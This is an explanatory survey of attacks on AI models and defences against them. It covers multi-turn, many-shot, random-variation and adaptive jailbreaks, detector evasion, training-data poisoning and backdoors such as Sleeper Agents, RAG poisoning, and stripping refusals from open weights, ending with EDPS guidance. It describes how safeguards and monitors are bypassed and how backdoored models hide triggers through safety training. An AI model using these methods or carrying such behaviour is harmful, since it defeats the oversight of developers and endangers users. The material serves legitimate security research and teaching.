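Progress in LLMs also helps attackers. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of the smaller GPT-5-mini to write general-purpose injections, the success rate against a small Qwen model rose from 10.7% to 45.2%. Safety training sometimes made the attacker LLM refuse to take part. In a few cases, it wrote an injection that contained an explicit warning to the target not to trust it.

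### Gradual escalation and many examples

A user can also reach a forbidden answer through a series of harmless questions. Someone talking to the book-club chatbot might ask how detective novels usually hide the culprit, then which of those tricks this novel uses, then which character each trick protects. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) called this approach Crescendo and compared it to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

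In Crescendo, each new question refers to the model's previous answer, so the attacker hardly has to mention the forbidden subject, and a filter that reads only the attacker's messages finds nothing to block. An LLM also tends to continue the pattern of recent text, and by then most of that text is its own answers, which have moved closer to the forbidden subject. If the model refuses, the attacker edits the last question and resubmits it, which removes the refusal from the conversation.

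Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendo by hand on ten forbidden tasks and seven chat systems, with at most four attempts each. The attack failed in only one of the 70 combinations, though in two others a filter caught the finished answer. They then had an LLM run the conversations, and on a standard set of requests its success rate on GPT-4 was 29% to 61% higher than that of other automated methods. Safety tests of the time mostly used fixed lists of single prompts, which can't include Crescendo because each of its questions depends on the previous answer.

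Many-shot jailbreaking uses a single, very long prompt. The attacker fills it with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. The attack became practical when context windows, the amount of text a model can process at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues found that the attack improves predictably, following a power law up to hundreds of examples. With n examples in the prompt,

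−log p(harmful answer | n examples) ≈ C · n^(−α)

where C and α depend on the model and the task. Take C = 10 and α = 0.5 as an illustration. A single example gives a loss of 10, which means a probability of about 0.005%. A hundred examples cut the loss to 1, and the probability rises to 37%. A safety test with only a few examples would therefore have found almost nothing.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* reports the same kind of power law for harmless tasks, where models also learn from examples in the prompt. The attack is therefore hard to remove without damaging this useful ability. According to Schaeffer, who worked on the study, further safety training only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the power law again in Llama 3.1 8B.

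Learning from examples may be only part of the explanation. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the content of prompts up to 128,000 tokens long and found that length mattered most. Repeated examples and even random filler text could get past the safety training. Perhaps models refuse less consistently in long contexts, which safety training may cover poorly.

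### Thousands of random variations

The simplest automated attack, Best-of-N, makes random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, and sends new versions until one works. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on 159 harmful requests, with up to 10,000 versions of each. It succeeded on 89% of the requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only 0.6% of the requests succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when sent once without changes.

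Most of that success came early. On GPT-4o, 100 versions of each request were enough for a 50% success rate and cost $9. Much of it was also luck, since a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. But the changes themselves also helped. With 500 tries, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeats of the original, depending on the model.

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of requests that had succeeded after N tries, roughly followed

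−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

This curve, fitted to the first 1,000 tries on text, predicted the result after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. A developer could in principle use such a forecast to estimate what an attacker with more resources would achieve.

The curve is much flatter than the formula for independent tries predicts, because requests differ in difficulty. Attacks succeed early on the easy requests, so most later tries are on the hard ones.

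*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the result isn't a true power law. The paper assumes that each request has its own level of resistance and that each random change adds a barrier of random height, which the model may or may not cross when it generates an answer. The exponent then grows slowly with N, so a forecast from a small number of tries would underestimate later success. With five fitted numbers per model, Biroli predicted results at 10,000 tries from data on the first 100.

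Some of Hughes and colleagues' own results also suggest this. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break. However, Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and mostly added noise to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, so the method may not forecast as well for commercial models or for attacks that alter the text.

### Images, audio and image generators

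Models that accept images or audio can also be attacked through those inputs. Hughes and colleagues wrote their requests into images with random fonts, colours and positions, or read them aloud and varied the speed, pitch and background noise. With up to 7,200 versions of each request, the image attack succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, and the audio attack on 71% of requests to its voice version. Text worked better on GPT-4o, succeeding on 87% of requests with the same number of tries. But on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate for audio was about 10 percentage points higher than for text.

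Attackers can also use the gradient attacks of the 2010s on images. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker with a model's weights can change a picture in small steps until a harmful answer becomes likely, without swapping tokens as GCG does. Zou and colleagues note that earlier attacks on multimodal models often needed to target only a single token of agreement, at a time when automated attacks on text were still unreliable. A picture altered this way can look ordinary to a person, so it could also carry a prompt injection. Sound waves are continuous too, but Hughes and colleagues tried many other audio attacks and found it hard to improve on random variation.

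Image generators usually have a filter on the user's prompt, another on the finished picture, or both. To get past a prompt filter, an attacker looks for a prompt s that solves

maximise similarity(E(s), E(s₀)) subject to the filter accepting s

Here s₀ is the forbidden prompt and E is the generator's text encoder, which turns words into the numbers that guide image generation. An unusual word or a meaningless string can have nearly the same encoding as a blocked word without being spelled like it. This is again a form of mismatched generalisation, because the generator can interpret more strings than the filter recognises. A filter on the finished picture is harder to evade through wording alone, but when a developer publishes the model, that filter is often a separate step in the code that a user can delete.

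Attacks carried out through conversation can also make a chatbot create images that it refuses to make on direct request. Russinovich and colleagues showed this with ChatGPT and Gemini by first using Crescendo to obtain a forbidden text, then asking for a picture to accompany it.

### Perplexity filters

GCG's suffixes look like random characters and fragments of words, which suggested an easy defence. A small LLM can compute a prompt's perplexity,

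PPL(x) = exp(L(x))

where L(x) is the average loss per token, and block prompts that score above a threshold. A perplexity of 50 means that the LLM was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens each time. Ordinary prose scores low and a GCG suffix very high.

Early tests of these filters were misleading because they measured how well the filters recognised the output of GCG, whose objective doesn't reward readable text. They gave little information about other jailbreaks. PAIR and TAP write fluent prose, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable prompts, combining and altering the best ones in each generation. In Mia and colleagues' tests, AutoDAN succeeded on 76% of the requests on which GCG always failed.

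An attacker can also make evasion part of the search. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, gave GCG a combined objective,

loss = (1 − λ) · loss(jailbreak) + λ · loss(evasion)

in which λ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding detection. They tried it on detectors that examine a model's internal activity. One of these, HiddenDetect, compares the activity with a pattern typical of refusals. It caught almost none of the new attacks, and 78% of them both escaped detection and jailbroke Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues' own detector still caught 85% of attacks tuned against it, but they designed those attacks themselves.

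### Random changes as a defence

SmoothLLM, a defence published in 2023, relies on the tendency of GCG's suffixes to fail when a few characters change. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. If a jailbreak has a 20% chance of surviving the changes in each copy, its chance of succeeding in a majority of ten copies is about 0.6%, assuming that the copies behave independently. If it has an 80% chance in each copy, the vote helps the attacker by raising the chance of success to about 97%.

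GCG suffixes, the main attack in the original tests, are fragile, but a readable prompt usually keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors. Across nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Mia and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced the average success rate only from 34% to 20%. The success rate of CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming problems, barely fell, from 62% to 60%. The extra copies also slowed responses, from an average of 72 seconds to 825 on a small Qwen model.

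SmoothLLM even made Llama-3.1-8B less safe on plainly harmful requests without a jailbreak, raising the share that got harmful help from 2.5% to 8.0%. The reason may be that random changes to a harmful request sometimes turn a refusal into an answer, as in the Best-of-N attack. Paraphrasing the prompt before the model reads it worked far better against the nine attacks, cutting average success to 0.7%, but the model then refused a third of harmless requests.

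### Circuit breakers

Filters and refusal training both depend on recognising an attack. In 2024, a team that included three of GCG's inventors tried to prevent harmful output whatever the prompt looked like, with a method they called circuit breakers. It changes the internal activity that a model needs in order to write harmful text. During training, a frozen copy of the original model and the model being changed read the same passages. Let h₀ and h be their internal activity, as vectors. On harmful text the training minimises

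max(0, cos(h₀, h))

which pushes the new activity away from the direction it used to take. On ordinary text it minimises the distance ‖h₀ − h‖, so that the model stays useful. If a jailbreak later gets the model to start a harmful answer, the altered activity should make it break down into nonsense.

The first tests were encouraging. Attacks that the training had not covered succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average, according to *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025). But these attacks all used a single turn. When the same study ran automated Crescendo conversations against the defended model, its scoring model rated 54.2% of them as successful. The researchers didn't fully trust that score, so they carried out five of the attacks by hand and confirmed that they worked.

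Hughes and colleagues broke the circuit-breaker defence with their unmodified Best-of-N attack, which succeeded on 52% of requests to a defended Llama 3 model, compared with 94% for an undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The defence helped, but a low success rate per attempt had obscured how many requests would eventually get through. Adaptive attacks in 2025 defeated it more thoroughly.

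### Simple attacks adapted to each model

By early 2024, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a reputation for robustness. PAIR and TAP almost always failed on it, and so did GCG under a strict judge. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes an attack that succeeded against it on all 50 requests tested, with GPT-4 as the judge. The attack adds a suffix to a handwritten prompt template and changes the suffix's tokens at random, keeping each change that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with a word of agreement. It needs the probabilities of the model's first token but no gradients.

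They varied the method according to what each model exposed. Claude's interface didn't provide probabilities, but it let customers write the beginning of the model's answer. By using that feature or reusing prompts from other models, they reached a 100% success rate on every Claude model they tried. They also reached 100% on R2D2, which its developers had trained specifically to withstand GCG. The developers had used a version of the adversarial training that worked best for image classifiers, but it prepared the model for only one kind of search.

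## From 2023: poisoned training data and altered model weights

Unlike jailbreaks and prompt injections, some attacks change a model's weights. An attacker can plant data that the developer will train on, or retrain a model whose weights are public. By 2023 there were hundreds of papers on poisoning, but most assumed that the attacker could alter the training set.

### Getting into the training data

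*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could poison training data. One exploits how curators publish large image collections. Because of storage costs and copyright, they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. By then, some of the domain names on the list will have expired, and anyone can buy one and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the collection later. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

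To see whether people still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image classifier on it. The classifier gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60% of cases. The researchers found no signs that someone had already used the attack.

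The other way in is through Wikipedia. Its editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia takes twice a month. The snapshot software reads the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict from the previous snapshot when it will reach article i:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ is the time the new snapshot starts, t₀′ is the time the previous snapshot started, and tᵢ′ is the time the previous snapshot reached the article. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes, and roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues used these figures to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that percentage.

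Both attacks have partial fixes. Curators can publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, for every image so users can discard any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets now do this. But when the researchers checked an older collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably just been resized or re-encoded. Wikipedia could hold back each snapshot for a day and apply its editors' corrections, which would catch about 90% of malicious edits.

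An attacker could also just post comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many planted comments would reach a training set. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages in a large web crawl, 71.9% of simulated comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

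0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Automated posting makes that feasible, though bot defences on real sites would raise the number.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

A backdoor is hard to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) dates the first backdoor in a neural network to 2013. A trigger can be a fixed phrase, but researchers have also split triggers across several messages in a conversation and used fine-tuning itself as the trigger.

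In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived training on good examples, training on human preferences and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. The researchers controlled the whole training process, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could plant a backdoor.

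*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes a test of a weaker attacker, who controls only 0.1% of the pre-training data. Poison that made the model reveal its prompt, favour certain claims or produce gibberish still had an effect after chat training. The gibberish attack worked even at 0.001%. A backdoor meant to turn off refusals did not survive chat training, so the result of *Sleeper Agents* doesn't apply to every backdoor an outsider might plant.

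### The 250-document study

These experiments measured poison as a share of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, a 0.1% share is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study below. Developers train larger models on more text, so it seemed that poisoning would get harder as models grew.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence against this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much and twice as much text,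 and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This behavior is harmless in itself, and they could measure it without training the models any further. They gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the text it generated next. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the average rise was above 200 for every size of model by the end of training.

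The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

(250 × 1,680) / (20 × 13 billion) = 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, about 22 times their share for the largest model, yet the attack worked on both. If the attack required a fixed share, the attacker would have needed about 22 times as many documents for the largest model. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned documents.

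They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. When they increased the amount of harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, gave similar results.

The study did not test models with more than 13 billion weights, or whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive realistic safety training. It also did not try to plant complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, in pre-training. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. Anthropic also argued that an attacker's main problem was getting any documents into the training data, not the number needed, because someone who could guarantee that a single page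 would be included could make that page longer.

### What later work found

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, so a victim working on that company's machines could set off the backdoor with an ordinary request.

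With this trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the 32-attempt rate was only 10.5%. Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a fake note about a software update, worked far better than sample conversations, which achieved only 3.2% with the file-path trigger.

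But 250 documents were not enough for this behaviour. Hu and colleagues used that number in five training runs, and none of the models produced the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, one run of the largest model produced it on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models, each trained once. These results vary too erratically to show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more for this behaviour. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple backdoor, not to every model or kind of poisoning.

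The effects of some poisoning also fade with later training. Graf and colleagues planted claims that favoured one brand over another, again as 0.1% of the training data. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, this raised the preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after instruction tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, although they were more vulnerable in the agent experiments.

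Adding clean data can also make poisoned data more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned examples meant to make a model answer in German when the user's name is Michael. A small Gemma model fine-tuned on the poisoned examples alone never answered Michael in German, but it did so 98.7% of the time when a large amount of clean data was mixed in. A developer who tested a suspicious batch of data by itself could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

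The share of poisoned data still matters when the goal is to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on ordinary text and found that the relative increase Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. One plausible reason for the difference is that a rare trigger never appears in clean text, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about it. An attacker who wants to change how a model handles ordinary words has to outweigh everything the clean data teaches about them.

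### Nightshade and the artists' case for poisoning

Image generators train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small fraction show any given thing. In one popular collection of 600 million images, only about 0.1% of the captions contain the word "dog", and more than 92% of nouns appear in fewer than 0.04% of captions. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used this scarcity to poison individual words.

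The simplest method is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This took 500 to 1,000 images per word, and a filter that checks whether captions match their pictures caught 89% of them. Nightshade instead starts with a picture x that really shows a dog and makes a small change δ, chosen to

minimise distance(F(x + δ), F(a)) while keeping δ hard to see

where a is a picture of a cat and F extracts the features that an image generator learns from. A person still sees a dog and the caption is correct, but the generator learns something closer to a cat. This applies the adversarial examples of the 2010s to training data.

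Fewer than 100 such images could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open model at the time, drew for a word. The effect spread to related words, so a user couldn't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" or a "husky" instead of a "dog". Poisoning 250 different words with 100 images each made the model worse at drawing everything. The number of poisoned images needed grew with the amount of clean data, to about 2% of the clean images related to the word.

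Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as self-defence for artists and other image owners. Artists can ask companies not to use their work, through opt-out lists or a file on their website, but companies can ignore these requests and artists have no reliable way of finding out. If enough artists poison the pictures they post, scraping without permission becomes risky, and companies have a reason to respect opt-outs or pay for clean copies. The argument about incentives is reasonable, but poisoning also harms people who use the model and researchers who download a public collection without knowing it contains poisoned images.

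The protection also depends on developers failing to remove the poison. The caption filter caught only 47% of Nightshade images, and removing them lowered the attack's success by less than 4%. Replacing captions with automatically generated ones lowered it by less than 6%. However, Shan and colleagues acknowledged that a developer might build a filter for these images specifically. Artists can't update pictures that someone has already downloaded, so a filter developed later would work on all of them.

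### Poisoned document stores

An attacker can poison a RAG system's document store by adding texts that state a false answer and resemble a likely question closely enough to be retrieved. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) found that five planted texts per question were enough to produce the attacker's answer 90% of the time, even in a store of millions. The size of the store offers little protection because the model reads only the few documents that best match the question, and most of those can be planted texts.

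Such a text need not contain any instructions. If a company's assistant retrieves five pages with the wrong bank details for a supplier, it can repeat those details while still following its developer's instructions. Training a model to ignore orders in retrieved documents therefore doesn't solve the problem. The defences tested in *PoisonedRAG* were also insufficient. *RevPRAG* (2024) proposes looking for signs of poisoning in the model's internal activity as it answers. Operators can delete a bad document as soon as they find it, which gives them an advantage over developers with poisoned training data. An agent's tools and long-term memory can be poisoned in similar ways.

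### Finding the poison

Developers can filter their training data or prefer trusted sources, as the EDPS also advised in 2024. But a filter has to be extremely thorough when a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model. If an attacker gets 2,500 documents into the raw data and the filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web pages with an LLM before training, which some developers do to improve quality, destroyed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The poison in the 250-document study was gibberish, so it might not survive rewriting.

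Defenders can also inspect the finished model. Models tend to memorise poisoned training data, so one scanner from 2026 has the model write text without a prompt and looks for traces of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this idea on a backdoor that reacted to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

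Looking inside the model gives a clearer signal when the trigger is already known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes internal features that almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. But some of those features only detected the trigger, and switching them off did not necessarily stop the triggered behaviour. Detection is harder when the defender doesn't know the trigger, because they have no triggered prompts to compare with ordinary ones.

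Anthropic still thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the developer can then examine both the data and the model. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can work whatever the trigger is.

### Removing refusals from open weights

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards without hiding anything in its training data. They can delete any guard classifier that came with it and fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Each training step makes those answers more likely, and nothing in the training rewards refusal. This usually takes far less data than teaching a new skill, because safety training left most of the underlying ability in place.

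Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. A business that trains a model on its own harmless documents may therefore need to test the model's safety again.

Editing the weights directly can also remove refusals. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in the models they studied depended largely on a single direction in the internal activity. If the model can no longer represent anything along that direction, it mostly stops refusing, while its other abilities change little. A company can withdraw a fine-tuning service or screen the data that customers upload, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

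Tamper-resistant training tries to make such changes fail. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning A and adjusts the weights θ to

minimise L_useful(θ) + λ · E[L_safe(A(θ))]

The first term keeps the model useful. The second is the average penalty for unsafe behaviour after the simulated attacks. The number λ sets the balance between them. This is a form of adversarial training in which the attacker changes the weights instead of the input. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that held through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat these safeguards, much as an attack unlike GCG had defeated R2D2.

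Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood, and the filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities. But the models could still use the missing information if a person or a search tool put it in the prompt. Filtering also suits only dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, because a model can learn to write a threatening letter from almost any large collection of English text.

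## 2024: what the European Data Protection Supervisor said about the threat

By 2024, EU institutions were deciding whether to use chatbots, transcription tools and other generative systems, and researchers had already shown how to attack most of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advised the institutions on what this meant for personal data, first in a set of orientations on June 3 and then in a technology report in November. Neither document contains experiments or attack success rates, so readers can only check the EDPS's assessment against other people's results.

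### Who wrote the advice, and for whom

The EDPS supervises how EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies handle personal data. Companies and national ministries answer to other authorities under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A separate law, Regulation 2018/1725, covers the EU's own bodies and sets out the Supervisor's duties (EDPS, 2026). Wojciech Wiewiórowski was the Supervisor in 2024.

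The EDPS is a member of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a separate body that also includes the national authorities. The Board published its own opinion on AI models in December 2024.

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the EDPS is also the market surveillance authority for AI systems that EU institutions use, according to its website. But it issued the June orientations only as a data protection authority, which helps explain what they cover. A chatbot that writes malware after a jailbreak is a security problem but doesn't necessarily involve personal data, unlike an assistant that forwards a colleague's medical certificate to a stranger.

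The orientations answer 14 questions, such as whether institutions may use generative AI and how they should inform the people affected. Only the thirteenth is about security, and its answer is a few paragraphs long. The EDPS kept the advice general because it wanted to cover many products and expected them to change quickly. It prescribed no specific technical measures and planned an update within twelve months.

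### Three named weaknesses

The EDPS told institutions to add controls for three "already known vulnerabilities" of generative systems and defined each in a one-sentence footnote. The table compares these definitions with the usual technical ones.

| Term | The EDPS's definition, paraphrased | Usual technical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | An attacker extracts information from a model by reverse-engineering it | Reconstructing private inputs or attributes from a model's outputs or internals |
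| Prompt injection | Malicious actors introduce malicious instructions as if they were harmless | Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's |
| Jailbreak | Malicious actors use jailbreaking techniques to disregard a model's safeguards | A user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse |

The EDPS uses "model inversion" broadly enough to include training-data extraction and perhaps theft of the model itself. This is adequate for a general warning, since all of these attacks can expose personal data, but it is less helpful for choosing a control. For example, OpenAI made it harder to copy its models' last layer by restricting access to token probabilities, but this would not have stopped the word-repetition attack on ChatGPT, which needed only the finished text. The term "reverse-engineering" also suggests specialist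 work on a model's internals, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced most of a novel when researchers simply asked it to continue.

The definition of prompt injection focuses on disguise. In one of the EDPS's examples, a fictional institution considers using a generative system to screen job applications. An applicant could add a line to a CV, in white text on a white page, asking any AI that reads it to give a high score. Human readers wouldn't see the line, but the model would receive it as ordinary text, and the attack could work whether or not the wording looked innocent.

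The footnote also leaves out who supplies the text. An institution that checked only what its own staff typed would miss the instruction in the CV. In the EDPS's example, the institution decides against the system, at least for now, because of possible bias and poor precision. The example doesn't mention that applicants might manipulate the system.

The definition of a jailbreak is circular, and it could also describe a prompt injection that gets past a filter. This overlap matters less here than a harm that neither term covers well. Someone who should not have access to personal data can get it from a RAG system by asking an ordinary question, without having to defeat a safeguard or inject an instruction.

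### What the EDPS advised

The EDPS traced the security risks of generative AI to unreliable training data, complex and opaque systems, the difficulty of testing them properly and weaknesses in their safeguards. It added that widely used models could spread risks across many services, and that the effect could be worse in critical areas such as health, where public bodies have few models to choose from. This concern is sound because a jailbreak that works on a popular model may work in every product built on it.

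Since risks evolve quickly, the EDPS wrote, institutions need to monitor them regularly and keep their risk assessments up to date. Since forms of attack can change, they also need access to advanced knowledge and expertise. It advised them to:

- train staff to recognise and deal with security risks
- use only datasets from trusted sources, and regularly verify and validate all datasets, including their own
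- consider red teaming to find unknown weaknesses
- test whether a RAG system leaks personal data from its document store.

The EDPS concluded that the lack of information about these risks and how they might develop called for "extreme caution". This meant detailed planning of IT security, continuous monitoring and specialised technical support.

Perhaps the most useful part of this advice is that institutions should keep checking whether their controls still work. The EDPS didn't say how to check, and the result depends heavily on the method. Shen and colleagues, for example, made a known jailbreak for GPT-3.5 much more successful just by adding typing errors. A red team that only ran prompts from a published list would have followed the EDPS's advice and still seriously underestimated the risk.

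The security answer ends with an example in which the fictional institution decides to run a speech-recognition system on its own computers instead of sending recordings to the developer's service. It also trains its IT staff and hires an outside auditor. Keeping the recordings in-house removes one way for them to leak, but it doesn't protect the system against malicious content in a recording. If the model's weights are on the institution's computers, an intruder who copies them gains white-box access. The institution also becomes responsible for installing updates.

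The orientations' guidance on impact assessments may have more practical effect than the security section. An institution must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk. If it finds risks that it can't reduce by reasonable means, it should consult the EDPS. Prompt injection could often raise the question of whether to consult, because nobody has a complete fix for it. An institution might have good reason to do so if it wanted an assistant to read outside email and send replies without human review. If the assistant could only draft replies for a person to check, the remaining risk would be much smaller.

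### The technology report of November 2024

The EDPS's *TechSonar reports* (2024) is part of an annual series on technologies that EDPS staff expect to become important within a few years. All six technologies chosen for this edition concerned AI. The report describes some attacks in more detail than the orientations do, although security isn't its main subject. In the foreword, Wiewiórowski warned that models may memorise parts of their training data, which attackers may then extract.

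#### Hidden instructions and talkative databases

The chapter on RAG explained that web pages can contain hidden text and instructions that LLMs take into account, and called this indirect prompt injection. The EDPS cited a talk from a 2023 security conference about hiding such instructions in images and sounds. The main omission in the June footnote had been this kind of attack, which reaches the model through a page that the system retrieves. The EDPS was mostly concerned that the resulting answers would mislead people who relied on them, and did not discuss what the instructions could make an assistant do with its tools.

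The EDPS also warned that unauthorised users might trick a RAG system into revealing confidential information. In a fictional example, a car rental company introduces a chatbot that can draw on its past cases. A customer asks how the company has handled road accidents in the south of France, then about a particular month in the coastal town of Agde. Next the customer asks what the company stores from police reports. The chatbot reveals that a driver tested positive for alcohol or drugs. The accident had been in the local news, so the customer could probably work out who the driver was, even without a name.

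The conversation resembles a Crescendo attack, except that the chatbot never refuses and there is no safeguard to wear down. Removing names from the files would not have solved the problem, because the place, month and event would still identify the driver.

The EDPS described RAG as a way for users to retrieve information from systems to which access is normally restricted. That describes the risk well, but the remedy it proposed, "careful model alignment", is weak. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers want, which makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ordinary software could check what each user is allowed to see before retrieving anything. A customer's chatbot would then never receive the police report, so no prompt could make it reveal the report's contents.

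The chapter also blurs the distinction between two ways a system can hold personal data. The EDPS wrote that specific questions could cause a RAG system to retrieve personal data inadvertently included in the model's training. But a RAG system retrieves documents from a store, and an operator can delete a police report from that store far more easily than remove its influence from a model's weights.

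#### Traces left by unlearning

In a chapter on machine unlearning, the EDPS distinguished exact methods, which aim for a model never trained on the data to be removed, from approximate ones, which adjust the existing weights. One exact method divides the training data among several sub-models, so the developer need not retrain all of them. Approximate methods are faster but may leave traces of the data.

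Unlearning can also create a new leak, because an attacker may be able to compare the model's outputs before and after the change. One simple way to do this, if the attacker can measure the loss L of both versions on a record x, is to compute

d(x) = L_after(x) − L_before(x)

Suppose the loss on one patient's note rises from 1.5 to 3.0, while the loss on similar notes stays near 3.0. The attacker can infer that the old model was trained on that note and that someone had it removed. A person who exercises the right to erasure could therefore become easier to identify. The risk is greatest with open models, because anyone can keep the old weights, but saved answers from a closed model might also reveal something.

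According to the EDPS, developers may use membership inference to verify that unlearning has worked. However, Hayes and colleagues later found that even strong membership attacks have trouble identifying most individual records in large LLMs, so a failed attack is poor evidence that the data has gone. The EDPS acknowledged that unlearning is hard to prove and said that unlearning alone cannot guarantee the right to be forgotten.

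#### The time before a fix

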